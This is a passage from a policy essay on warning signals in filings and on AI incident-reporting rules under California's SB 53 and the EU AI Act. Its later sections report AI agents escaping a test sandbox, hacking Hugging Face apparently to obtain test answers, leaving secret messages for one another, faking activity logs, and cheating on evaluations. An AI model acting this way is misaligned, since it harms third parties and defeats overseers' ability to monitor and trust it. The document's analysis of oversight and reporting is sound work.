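2. It scores each bank on 31 themes, such as real estate or commercial paper, by how closely the bank's wording matches the vocabulary of that theme.
3. It multiplies the scores of every pair of banks. If two banks score 0.6 and 0.5 on real estate, the pair scores 0.30. If the second bank scores only 0.1, the pair scores 0.06.
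4. For each quarter, it measures how closely the share prices of each pair moved together.
5. It calculates how much the pairs' theme scores help to explain those joint movements, beyond what the banks' size, industry and accounts already explain.

In theory, investors who become nervous about property loans will sell the shares of all the banks exposed to them. Those shares then move together more than usual, and the filings show what the banks have in common.

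On average, the ordinary factors explained 8.1% of the variation in joint movements, and the themes explained another 1.2 percentage points. The themes' contribution ranged from 0.1 to 3.0 points. Hanley and Hoberg treat a contribution that is unusually high compared with the 1998 to 2003 average as a sign that risk is building.

| Indicator | When it first looked abnormal |
|---|---|
| Risk themes in filings, combined with share prices | Second quarter of 2005 |
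| The same model with accounting data and no text | Just after the first quarter of 2007 |
| VIX, which measures expected swings in American share prices | 2008 |

The text-based signal peaked at the end of 2006, almost two years before Lehman failed. Among the themes it identified, real estate and early loan repayment stood out in 2005, credit cards in late 2006, and commercial paper in the first quarter of 2007, some months before investors refused to renew the conduits' paper. Banks more exposed to these themes had worse returns in the crisis and failed more often.

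The method combined company filings with share prices, and neither gave strong evidence alone until it was too late. One reason is that a new disclosure rule can make every bank write about a risk at once, even if the risk has not grown.

That problem may not have gone away entirely. The model uses the previous year's filings, so the peak at the end of 2006 is based on reports for 2005, the first under the SEC's risk-factor rule. If the rule made banks describe their risks more consistently, the software would have matched banks with similar risks more easily, and the signal would have risen even if the danger had not. The rule can't explain the first rise, in the spring of 2005, which came before it.

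Knowledge of the crisis may have influenced Hanley and Hoberg's results, although they took precautions. They set out the method in a grant application before they ran any tests, and each quarter's calculation uses only earlier filings. But they applied in 2014, and they chose the 31 themes by inspecting the whole period up to 2015, with help from the academic literature on financial crises. When they tested narrower themes, they entered words like "subprime" for the American crisis and "Greece" for the European one, which nobody would have known to do in 2004. They acknowledge that one crisis is a single data point.

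In a second version, software chooses the themes afresh each year and people only remove boilerplate. This version found many of the same risks before 2008, which is probably the best evidence that hindsight did not produce the result. It also picked out "education loans" in 2011 and "weather events" in 2013, and neither led to a banking crisis.

Hanley and Hoberg point out that the signal did not rise when technology shares crashed in 2000 or after the attacks of September 2001, neither of which seriously harmed banks. This is weaker evidence than it seems that the signal avoids false alarms, because both events fall within the years they used as a baseline. The signal rose again after 2008. Themes such as mergers, real estate and short-term funding stood out from early 2013, and shares in banks exposed to them did badly between December 2015 and February 2016, but no crisis like that of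 2008 followed.

Another doubt concerns securitisation and executive pay, which hardly registered as themes before the crisis, although many people blamed them afterwards. Hanley and Hoberg suggest that pay was not really to blame, and cite other research that supports this. They may be right, but the method can hardly be wrong if a theme that rises counts as a warning and one that doesn't counts as harmless.

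A supervisor who had run this software in 2005 would have learned that investors were becoming more alert to property risk at banks, which would have been a good reason to examine banks' property loans three years before the worst of the crisis. The software would not have revealed how much Citigroup had promised to its vehicles, or Lehman's Repo 105 trades, because it can only analyze what banks disclose.

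### Language models that already know the ending

Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can read filings far more flexibly than software that counts words. In *Financial Statement Analysis with Large Language Models*, Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev (2024) gave GPT-4 companies' balance sheets and income statements and asked whether profits would rise or fall the following year. GPT-4 was right about 60% of the time, compared with about 53% for professional analysts.

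They first removed the companies' names and the dates, because a model trained on news up to 2023 can draw on reports of Enron's collapse. Sarkar and Vafa (2024), in *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*, gave a model transcripts of calls between companies and investors from late 2019 and asked it to list the risks the companies faced. Some of the answers mentioned Covid-19, which showed that later information had leaked into them.

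A language model's training data may include the fates of the companies whose old filings it is tested on, which creates the same hindsight problem that Fischhoff found in people. Removing company names only partly fixes this, because an unusual set of accounts may still identify a company. The safest test uses filings from after the model's training data ends, but that leaves at most a year or two of bankruptcies, very few of them at large companies. Claims that a 2026 model would have predicted Lehman's collapse therefore deserve little trust.

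### Auditors' doubts

Two other kinds of warning in company filings are close to a yes or a no, so it is possible to count how often they are right. The first is the auditor's going-concern opinion. American auditors must include one in their report on a company's accounts if they have substantial doubt that the company can stay in business for another year.

*Audit Reporting for Going-Concern Uncertainty* (Carson, Fargher and colleagues, 2013), a review of the research, reports that auditors had given a going-concern warning before only about 50% to 60% of bankruptcies. Of the companies that received one, 80% to 90% did not fail in the following year.

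At the midpoint of each range, auditors would flag 55 of every 100 companies about to go bankrupt, along with roughly 310 that would survive the year. This estimate is rough because the two ranges come from different samples. Still, a flagged company's 10% to 20% chance of bankruptcy is high for such a rare event, and a lender who sees the opinion has good reason to ask questions.

The false alarms are hard to interpret. Some companies survive because the auditor's opinion frightens the owners into putting in more money. In other cases the opinion may do damage, because many loan agreements let the bank demand its money back if the auditor doubts that the company will survive. Auditors therefore have a reason to stay quiet about a company that might survive, and they have another because the company pays their fee.

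Missed warnings are easier to understand when the company is a bank, because banks can fail in days. KPMG signed a clean audit report on Silicon Valley Bank's parent company on 24 February 2023, two weeks before regulators closed the bank.

Auditors have changed their habits under pressure. Geiger, Raghunandan and Rama (2005), in *Recent Changes in the Association between Bankruptcies and Prior Audit Opinions*, studied companies that went bankrupt between 2000 and 2003 and found that auditors were more likely to have warned about those that failed after December 2001, when Enron went bankrupt. This doesn't show that auditors had become better at identifying which companies would fail, because warning more readily catches more bankruptcies and probably also raises more false alarms.

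### Control weaknesses that companies did not report

The second warning comes from the company's own managers. Under section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, they must assess each year whether the company's internal controls, such as checks on who can record a sale, are good enough to keep serious errors out of the accounts. If the controls are not good enough, the managers must report a material weakness. At larger companies, the auditor must also give an opinion on the controls.

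Rice and Weber (2012), in *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, studied companies that had to correct their published accounts because of errors caused by weak controls. Only about 32% had reported the weakness while the accounts were wrong, and the share fell over time. Large companies, companies that needed to raise money and clients of the big audit firms were less likely to have reported it, while companies already in financial distress were more likely to.

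Two thirds of the warnings were therefore missing, and they were missing more often where more investors would have read them. The warning chain broke at the first step if managers didn't know about the weakness, or at the third if they knew and didn't report it.

Rice and Weber had to choose companies by outcome, because missed warnings can only be counted by starting from the harm. But this method may overstate the number of missed warnings. A company that has just admitted to false accounts can hardly claim that its controls were sound, so managers and auditors may describe a weakness in retrospect that even a careful person would not have found beforehand. The method also cannot measure false alarms, because the sample contains no companies whose accounts were right.

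Companies do not seem to be penalized for failing to report weak controls. In a later paper, *Does SOX 404 Have Teeth?* (2015), Rice, Weber and Wu found that after companies corrected their accounts, shareholder lawsuits and changes of management were more likely at those that had reported their weak controls earlier. The earlier reports may have helped plaintiffs argue that managers knew about the problem. These results give a manager who wants to keep his job little reason to report a weakness that nobody else has noticed.

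### Hits and false alarms

| Warning | Harm | Harms that the warning preceded | Warnings that the harm followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Going-concern opinion | Bankruptcy, mostly within a year | 50% to 60% | 10% to 20% |
| Reported control weakness | Correction of accounts because of weak controls | About 32% | Unknown |
| Rise in the bank risk signal | Banking crisis | 1 of 1 | 1 of 2 |
| Heavily rewritten report | Low share returns, sometimes bankruptcy | Average effect only | Average effect only |

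The counts for the bank signal are crude, and they depend on treating the rise after 2013 as a false alarm. Someone who thinks the fall in bank shares in early 2016 was serious enough to count as harm would treat that rise as a correct warning.

The going-concern opinion is the only one of these signals with a usable figure in both columns, and the only one in which an outsider with access to the company's books judges the company. The text-based signals are better suited to someone who watches thousands of companies and can respond with little effort, as the SEC can. Since 2002 the law has required the SEC to review every listed company's filings at least once every three years, so its staff already have to decide whose to read first. They could start with the companies that have rewritten their reports. Even if nine in ten turned out to be fine, little would be lost, because the staff would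 have had to read those filings anyway.

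## What AI reporting rules have caught and missed so far

Rules that make companies report on AI systems have produced far less data than the thousands of filings on which researchers can test risk sections and audit opinions. The oldest important American rule dates from June 2021, when NHTSA, the car safety agency, ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving. Developers of the largest general-purpose models have had reporting duties only since August 2025 in the European Union and January 2026 in California, so the evidence on those rules comes mostly from a single year.

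### Crash reports for automated cars

NHTSA's order covers driverless cars and driver-assistance systems, which steer and brake while a person supervises. A company must report a serious crash if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. Companies originally had one day after learning of the worst crashes to report them, and NHTSA extended the deadline to five days in 2025.

The crash totals are hard to interpret. In the first batch of data, which NHTSA published in June 2022, carmakers reported 392 crashes with driver-assistance systems over about ten months, and 273 of them involved Teslas. But NHTSA did not know how many miles each make's cars had driven with the system on. Teslas also send crash data to the company automatically, and many other cars did not, so Tesla probably learned of a larger share of its crashes. As with the air bag complaints about the Chevrolet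 Cobalt, nobody had a good estimate of how many reports to expect.

Individual reports have been more useful. In October 2024 NHTSA opened an investigation of 2.4 million Teslas because of four reports of crashes in glare, fog or dust while the company's most advanced driver-assistance system was on. One of the crashes had killed a pedestrian eleven months earlier. Carmakers' early warning reports are mostly counts, but each of these described one crash and its conditions, so four were enough for NHTSA to ask specifically how well the system works when its cameras have poor visibility.

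The order covers only crashes, so a driverless car that blocks an ambulance without hitting anything does not trigger a report. In July 2026 NHTSA wrote to developers of driverless cars about "a clear pattern" of their vehicles interfering with police and other first responders, according to Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026).

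### Cruise's incomplete report

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a robotaxi owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise reported the crash to NHTSA the next day, as the order required, but neither that report nor the update it filed within ten days mentioned the dragging. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise met officials on 3 October. In those meetings, staff relied on a video to convey what had happened, but a poor internet connection interrupted it and nobody described what it showed.

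California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it learned of the dragging from another government agency. On 24 October, 22 days after the crash, it suspended Cruise's permits to run cars without drivers. In 2024 Cruise paid NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty, and in a separate criminal case it admitted filing a false report and agreed to a $500,000 fine.

Cruise knew about the dragging and the rule covered the crash, but the warning failed at the third step, truthful reporting. Regulators soon learned what had happened because more than one agency was asking and a video existed. Had Cruise's written report been their only source, they would have learned only about a collision that a human driver started, which is much less worrying than a robotaxi moving off with a person under it.

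In August 2025 NHTSA opened a query into a different fault, late reporting by Tesla. The company had submitted many crash reports several months or more after the crashes, although the order required them within one or five days. Tesla blamed its data collection and said it had fixed the problem. Late reports give other drivers using the same software less warning.

### What California requires of frontier developers

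California's SB 53 applies to companies that train the largest general-purpose AI models. It has four main disclosure duties.

- Large developers must publish a safety framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risk, and they must follow it.
- Developers must publish a transparency report with each new model.
- They must report a critical safety incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury.
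- Large developers must send the same office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models inside the company. *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* gives the schedule as every three months, or another reasonable interval that the developer chooses.

"Large" means annual revenue above $500 million. A California State Assembly committee analysis defines catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. According to the analysis, the bill sets no particular standards for the published documents and leaves developers to explain whether and how they manage such risks.

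Published frameworks have already let outsiders check a company's conduct against its own promises. Fortune (2026) reported that in February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, compared OpenAI's launch of a coding model with OpenAI's framework and alleged that the company had skipped safeguards it had promised. OpenAI said it had complied with the law.

The incident reports depend on a narrow definition. A critical safety incident is one of four things:

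1. Somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and death or injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

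The first three categories require harm to have already happened, so a report can only help prevent the next incident. Only the fourth could cover a precursor, as nuclear event reports do. New York and Illinois have passed laws with the same definition, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026).

### What the EU requires

The EU AI Act puts a shorter and vaguer duty on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. Article 55, quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires them to report relevant information about serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, adds deadlines of five days for cybersecurity breaches and 15 days for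 serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists an "early warning system" as the first aim of incident reporting. However, the guidance concerns a separate duty on providers of high-risk systems, and Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025) describes it as covering only that duty. Providers of general-purpose models instead have a reporting template from November 2025.

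### The July breach

In early July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of its agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own. It had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks and confined the agents to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. The agents escaped, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to find the answers to the test.

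Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the attack with its own testing, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July and OpenAI announced its part on 21 July, so the public heard first from the victim, which neither AI law requires to report. By the end of the month, Hugging Face had published a 23-page account, while OpenAI had added seven bullet points to its first post, as Fortune noted.

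California's law produced no report in this case. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said that the breach "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Nobody had died or been hurt, which ruled out the first and third categories, and the damage was far from catastrophic.

The remaining category was deception, and in July Arnold and Llerena thought the breach might meet some of its conditions. KQED wrote that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion as covering only tests designed to provoke deception, and OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking. They were unsure whether the agents had deceived anyone, because nobody outside the company knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they did. The hardest condition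 to meet was a materially higher catastrophic risk, since the breach caused no injuries and little financial loss.

Some of the missing facts came out after Snow spoke. In late August the research groups METR and Redwood Research, which OpenAI had allowed to investigate, reported that the agents left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the message board, and about 700 joined the attack. The faked logs make the deception condition much easier to meet, but the condition about catastrophic risk still has to be met. The Office of Emergency Services did not change its view, and a spokesperson told Mission Local that the law was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

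The developer has to decide whether an event fits the definition before anyone else has the facts, and it has a stake in the answer. Arnold and Llerena object that the law requires a developer to already have the information that a report is meant to produce.

Even a broader definition would not have sped up disclosure much in this case. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July, so a 15-day deadline would have fallen on 4 August, two weeks after its public announcement. The report would also have lacked detail, since the law requires little more than the date and a short description.

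### Whether OpenAI had to tell the EU

OpenAI notified the AI Office about the Hugging Face breach, but lawyers disagree about whether it had to. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the breach probably falls outside the reporting duty because the EU AI Act exempts testing before a model reaches the market. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

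The disagreement depends partly on which model was responsible. OpenAI said it was chiefly an internal research model that it had never released. But GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and as the European DIGITAL SME Alliance points out, that model was on sale in Europe. If the same agents had run only on the unreleased model, OpenAI would have had a stronger case for silence, although the danger to Hugging Face would have been just as great.

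### The other incidents

After OpenAI's announcement, other cases came out within weeks.

| Incident | When it happened | Who made it public | Report to a regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | July 2026 | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | EU yes, California no |
| Three organisations (Anthropic) | From April 2026 | Anthropic, 30 July | None known |
| A third-party service (Meta) | During a cybersecurity test | Meta, 6 August | None known |
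| German wiki (OpenAI) | Spring 2026 | Outside researchers and Reuters, early September | EU, accounts conflict |
| RubyGems (OpenAI) | May 2026 | Outside researchers, 11 September | No formal EU report by 18 September |

Anthropic found its cases by reviewing its own past tests after a competitor's accident. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), three Claude models had broken into real organisations during misconfigured evaluations that went back to April, so the records had presumably existed for months. Meta also blamed a misconfiguration, in a test that an outside company ran for it (Associated Press, via SHOOTonline, 2026).

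For two months, OpenAI's agents occupied a dormant German-language wiki, where they wrote about 18,000 posts and passed messages to each other. The warning process failed at its first step, detection. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that outside researchers found the activity, which neither OpenAI's monitoring nor the AI Office had detected. Reuters established that OpenAI's leadership later knew about the case for some weeks before the company confirmed it on 5 September.

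It is unclear whether or when OpenAI reported the wiki to the EU. TNW, citing Reuters, says a Commission spokesperson confirmed a report but would not give its date. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published on 18 September, says OpenAI did not report it. Both accounts seem to be based on the same spokesperson's remarks. A published register with dates would have shown whether and when OpenAI made a report.

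Euractiv's reporting is firmer on an incident at RubyGems, an online registry of software packages. The researchers who revealed it said OpenAI's agents had tried to exploit a security flaw in May. A Commission spokesperson confirmed that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in touch with OpenAI but had received no formal report. OpenAI said the agents had used the site for harmless tasks and to fetch public information, and that it could not confirm the rest. If OpenAI is right, there may have been nothing serious to report.

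The Commission followed up with requests for information in the autumn. It could not enforce such requests before August, and it has limited capacity to use the answers. Agence Europe reported earlier in the year that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety.

The longest list of incidents came from an investigation. On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI for public nuisance and unfair competition. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* says that, according to the complaint, OpenAI had publicly reported 27 losses of control but told investigators of more than 80. By that count, its public reports covered about a third at most. Not all of the 80 were attacks, and no court has tested the claims yet.

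Bonta also alleges that OpenAI withheld "the full universe of incidents" and answered subpoenas mostly with material it had already published, according to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (2026). OpenAI told the Associated Press that it had made an "extensive and transparent effort" since July and that the suit singled it out for a problem every major laboratory has (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). Anthropic's and Meta's disclosures support OpenAI's last point.

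### What anyone could have read before July

Frontier developers release most new models with a system card, a report on what the model can do and how it behaved in tests. Outside groups such as METR also publish evaluations. Several of these documents described behaviour related to the July breach.

In February OpenAI classified a coding model as capable enough to help cause serious cyber harm. In April Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview described a test in which a researcher asked an early version to break out of an isolated system and send a message. The model succeeded, then went further into the internet than it had been asked to. METR had also reported that models "routinely attempted to cheat on our hardest evaluation tasks". One model, asked to update a web application, instead produced a picture of a fake version. In June METR published an assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol,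 which had also cheated in its tests, and cautioned that the resulting estimates of the model's abilities were not robust.

The spring events were closer to what happened in July, but OpenAI had not published them. The four tests from the section on hindsight give these results.

| Evidence | On record | Specific | Distinguishable | In time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's cyber classification, February | Yes | No, it covers ability and not escape | No | Yes, five months |
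| Anthropic's system card, April | Yes | Partly, another company's model and a requested escape | Uncertain | Yes, three months |
| METR's findings on cheating, to June | Yes | Partly, cheating but no break-in | No | Yes, weeks to months |
| OpenAI's agents on the wiki and RubyGems, spring | Only in logs and on the sites | Yes | Uncertain | Yes, if anyone had noticed |

METR's findings fail the third test because they describe cheating as routine. A reader who treated each case as a sign of a coming break-in would have raised many false alarms. The findings do predict something about the *kind* of accident to expect. A model that looks for shortcuts may well hack its way to the answers when given a hacking test with its filters off. Seeing this beforehand would have required combining two documents, which is easier to do in hindsight.

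The precaution was small compared with the harm, though. Anyone who read METR's report in June had good reason to check that a hacking test could not reach the internet. That check is worth making before every such test, just as the advice to keep away from a burning fertiliser warehouse was worth giving at all 104 Texas sites. OpenAI was the only reader that could have made the check, because the Office of Emergency Services receives reports but does not supervise tests, and the AI Office did not get its enforcement powers until three weeks after the breach.

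Bonta's complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", but that claim was made in hindsight. Ariel Herbert-Voss, OpenAI's first security hire, told KQED that a focus of the job there had been models cheating their way through a company's own infrastructure. That is also a recollection from after the attack, though the lawsuit may produce memos written before it.

The spring incidents are the best candidates for a missed warning. OpenAI has acknowledged that it detected irregular activity in May, about two months before the breach, according to Mission Local. Agents had already left their test environment and used an outside website to coordinate, which was part of what the July agents did. But if OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times in all, a single episode in May may not have looked unusual to the people who saw it. That depends on what they knew, which METR and Redwood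 agreed not to examine. OpenAI limited their review to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, and they did not assess its safeguards or the quality of its investigation.

### What remains confidential

The summaries of internal-use risk are the one California disclosure that might have covered OpenAI's situation in advance, because they concern models that the public cannot use. Nobody outside the state government and the companies can say what the summaries contained, because the law exempts them and the incident reports from public records requests, as the text on Counsel Stack shows. It is also uncertain whether a hacking test counts as "internal use". Even if it does, a company would have had to send California a summary of the risk of its own agents escaping only if it had assessed that risk.

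State officials may share incident reports with legislators, but they may redact them first (CalMatters, 2025). It is also not known how many reports they have received. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". The number of reports alone could not settle this, because companies could be fully complying without filing any if no event has met the definition of an incident.

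*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the law's purpose as generating evidence for later policy. The argument over the July breach has produced some, including a state panel's proposal to cut the 15-day deadline to 48 hours. As with the lift forms, this learning came after an accident.

In July KQED warned that silence from other developers, including Meta, Google DeepMind, xAI, Mistral and the Chinese developers, did not mean that nothing had happened. Meta made its disclosure about two weeks later. In 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must give the governor and legislature its first yearly report on critical safety incidents. The report must be anonymous and aggregated, and it does not have to cover the internal-use summaries.

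## Which lessons carry over to frontier AI

California's legislators can propose changes to SB 53 from 7 December 2026, probably before the Office of Emergency Services publishes its first annual incident report. They will have to decide how far to rely on disclosure, which AI policy researchers disagree about.

### The case for starting with disclosure

SB 53 follows the "trust but verify" approach that Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) set out in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. Governor Gavin Newsom asked for the report in September 2024, the same month he vetoed a bill that would have required safety tests of some models before release.

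Bommasani and colleagues note that developers know far more about their models than anyone else and publish little of it. A 2024 index of 14 developers gave them an average score of 31% for openness about how they reduce risks. Without that information, a legislature can't tell whether the developers' own precautions are good enough. The report compares this with the energy industry, where companies understood the effects of fossil fuels on the climate but did not fully share what they knew with policymakers.

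In *Trust but Verify*, Singer and colleagues argue that disclosure helps with an "evidence dilemma": a government that regulates AI early may get stuck with rules that don't work, while one that waits leaves people exposed to serious risks. Disclosure lets a government learn in the meantime. They do not think disclosure is enough in the long run, and they want California to build up independent assessment and make sure it learns of serious incidents.

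This is mainly an argument about learning, and the nuclear industry's event reports support it. It is less clear whether SB 53 is producing that learning. Most of what the public knows about the July breach came from Hugging Face, OpenAI's voluntary statements and outside researchers, and the law required no incident report.

### Two opposite doubts

Adam Thierer, a policy analyst who favours light regulation of technology, argues that broad disclosure mandates produce little useful information and may backfire. Investors reacted less to corporate risk sections as those sections grew, which gives his argument some support. Cost is another worry. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, who runs a company that makes AI control systems, says stricter rules could become a "moat" protecting established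 developers from smaller ones.

Kimura's objection is weaker against SB 53 as it stands, because the duty to publish a safety framework starts at $500 million in annual revenue. Bommasani and colleagues point out that companies already produce much of this information for their own use. The objection would be stronger if a state required constant monitoring of every developer.

Other critics think disclosure is too weak a requirement. Some scholars warn of "transparency washing", in which companies publish documents but change nothing else. Bommasani and colleagues accept that transparency is "often insufficient" without outside checks. But the opioid case suggests that giving regulators more power isn't always enough either, because the DEA took years to act even though it had accurate data and could suspend a pharmacy the same day.

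### Six conditions

The historical cases suggest six conditions that help a report lead to timely action. AI reporting doesn't fully meet any of them.

*A countable unit with an expected rate.* CDC could estimate how many sick babies to expect because it knew roughly how many doses of RotaShield doctors had given. Nobody can make such an estimate for AI incidents. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, found no agreed definition of an AI incident. The July breach could count as one incident or as about 700, one for each agent involved. California's lawsuit alleges more than 80 losses of control at OpenAI, but the rate depends on how many tests the company ran. It would be about one in 100 if the company ran 8,000 tests and about one in 100,000 if it ran 8 million.

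NRC analysts understand how nuclear plants fail well enough to calculate how much protection a plant loses when a generator breaks. AI researchers have measured some failures too. According to Bommasani and colleagues, OpenAI's o1 model tried to disable an oversight mechanism in 5% of tests in which researchers led it to believe that it was being monitored and would be shut down. Unlike a generator, however, an AI model can cheat on its tests. METR warned in June 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating had made estimates of its abilities unreliable. Researchers can name some ways in which models fail, but they can't yet use them to calculate a trustworthy probability of an accident.

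People other than the filer can detect misbehavior when AI agents reach other people's computers. In 2026 Hugging Face noticed the July attack itself, and outside researchers found the activity on the German wiki and RubyGems. SB 53 also lets members of the public report incidents to the state, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. None of this helps if a model misbehaves only on its developer's own systems, which only the developer monitors.

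*A recipient with staff and power.* In the EU, the recipient is the AI Office, which has been able to fine developers since August 2026 but had only 40 people working on AI safety earlier that year. In California, it is the Office of Emergency Services, which cannot order a developer to stop anything. Its expertise may be improving, as Michael Chen, who co-wrote *Trust but Verify*, now works there.

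*Protection for those who report.* SB 53 protects employees who report certain risks. An earlier version of the bill also covered contractors, according to the California State Assembly, but the final law does not. Contractors may be the ones who see the problem. For example, an outside company was running the test in which Meta's model got into a third party's service. Outside evaluators face a milder version of the same problem. Rif Saurous of METR told a state Senate hearing in October 2026 that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the developers, as reported in CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

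*A warning has to arrive early enough for its reader to respond.* OpenAI detected irregular activity in May, about two months before the breach. If a rule had required the company to report it within 15 days, a reader would have had around six weeks to respond. OpenAI could have checked in that time whether its tests could reach the internet, but a state with no inspectors and no power to intervene probably could not have responded. California's expert panel published its recommendations four months after the breach.

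### What is different about AI

Nuclear plants run for decades, so a lesson about a relief valve stays useful for years. AI developers replace their leading models within months, so a report on one model may be of little use for understanding the next.

A model can also become more capable after training. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) points out that tools, memory and extra computing time all add to what a model can do, while the legal thresholds count only the computing used in training. The EU presumes systemic risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. In Ansari's example, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations of training in one design might take only 10²⁴ in another that works through each problem many times. The two systems could be equally dangerous, but only the first would be above the threshold. The warning chain therefore breaks at its second step, which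 is what the rule covers.

There are also very few comparable events. Hanley and Hoberg could test their warning signal on more than 10,000 bank filings, whereas the AI incidents that became public in the summer of 2026 came from three companies. Nuclear regulators also had few events to study, so they scored near misses. AI regulators could try that too, but they lack the engineering models that make the nuclear scores possible.

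An AI model can also cause harm before anyone outside the company has used it. Cars and medicines mostly hurt people after they are sold, and reporting systems for those industries start at the sale. OpenAI had never released the main model in the July breach. SB 53's transparency report is due when a developer releases a model, which is too late for an accident during testing. Biological research may be a better precedent than cars or medicines, because its safety rules apply inside the laboratory whether or not a product leaves it.

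### Proposed repairs

| Proposal | Step of the warning chain | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Near-miss reports, kept separate from liability | What the rule covers; whether the report is true | Researchers' proposal |
| Independent verification | Whether the report is true | California has passed two framework laws |
| Monitoring during training | Whether the filer knows; what the rule covers | OpenAI asked for it in August |
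| Incident reports within 48 hours | Whether the reader acts in time | California panel's recommendation |
| Incidents in financial filings | Who receives the report | General rules on risk only |
| Emergency shutdown orders | Power to act; acting in time | California panel's recommendation |

**Near misses.** Wei and Heim compared reporting in nine industries and found that few systems serve both learning and accountability. People are less likely to report their mistakes to a regulator that can fine them, so a government that wants both may need separate systems. The FAA runs at least eight voluntary programmes, for pilots, flight attendants, technicians and others. Several channels help fill gaps. One study estimated that the FAA learns of 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife. Most of those reports came through one system, but at least ten others contributed.

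An AI version could let engineers, contractors and testing firms report in confidence to a body that cannot punish them. Companies have reason to want this protection too, because their admissions may end up in a lawsuit like California's, but they have a weaker claim to it. Aviation mostly protects individuals who report their own accidental violations, and a general amnesty for developers would remove one of the few penalties for losing control of an agent. Voluntary reports are also limited to what people know. Pilots of the 737 MAX could not report what Boeing had not told them.

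California's two new laws on independent verification are SB 813, which sets up a framework for organisations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors. OpenAI backed bills on both subjects, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation*. The state's panel recommends going further by having California license the verifiers. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that they would test models continuously and give regulators unredacted findings.

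AI auditors could face the same conflict of interest as financial auditors. Lehman's auditor accepted the Repo 105 policy while Lehman was paying its fees. The panel therefore suggests that state officials might assign evaluations to auditors, so that developers no longer choose their own. This seems to be the most valuable detail in the proposal. Independent experts are also scarce, and people move between policy work and AI companies. For example, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led the 2025 California report, is now Anthropic's chief global affairs officer.

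Illinois may provide a comparison with California. When Bommasani and colleagues wrote in 2025, Illinois legislators were considering yearly audits by outside firms. The state has since passed a law with stronger requirements than California's SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026). SB 53 once included yearly audits starting in 2030, but legislators removed them.

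In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to make developers monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. It defined these incidents narrowly, as conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. That definition would cover the Hugging Face breach, but perhaps not agents' use of a neglected wiki to pass messages, which may have been the more useful warning. People outside the company would also learn nothing from the monitoring unless the law required developers to report the results.

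OpenAI says it already monitors Astra's complete activity records, including the model's written reasoning, and requires an alignment evaluation before wider use inside the company. Technology does not seem to be the main obstacle for other companies either. Ansari rates 15 of 20 methods for overseeing models in use as having commercial technology behind them, provided the company running the model cooperates.

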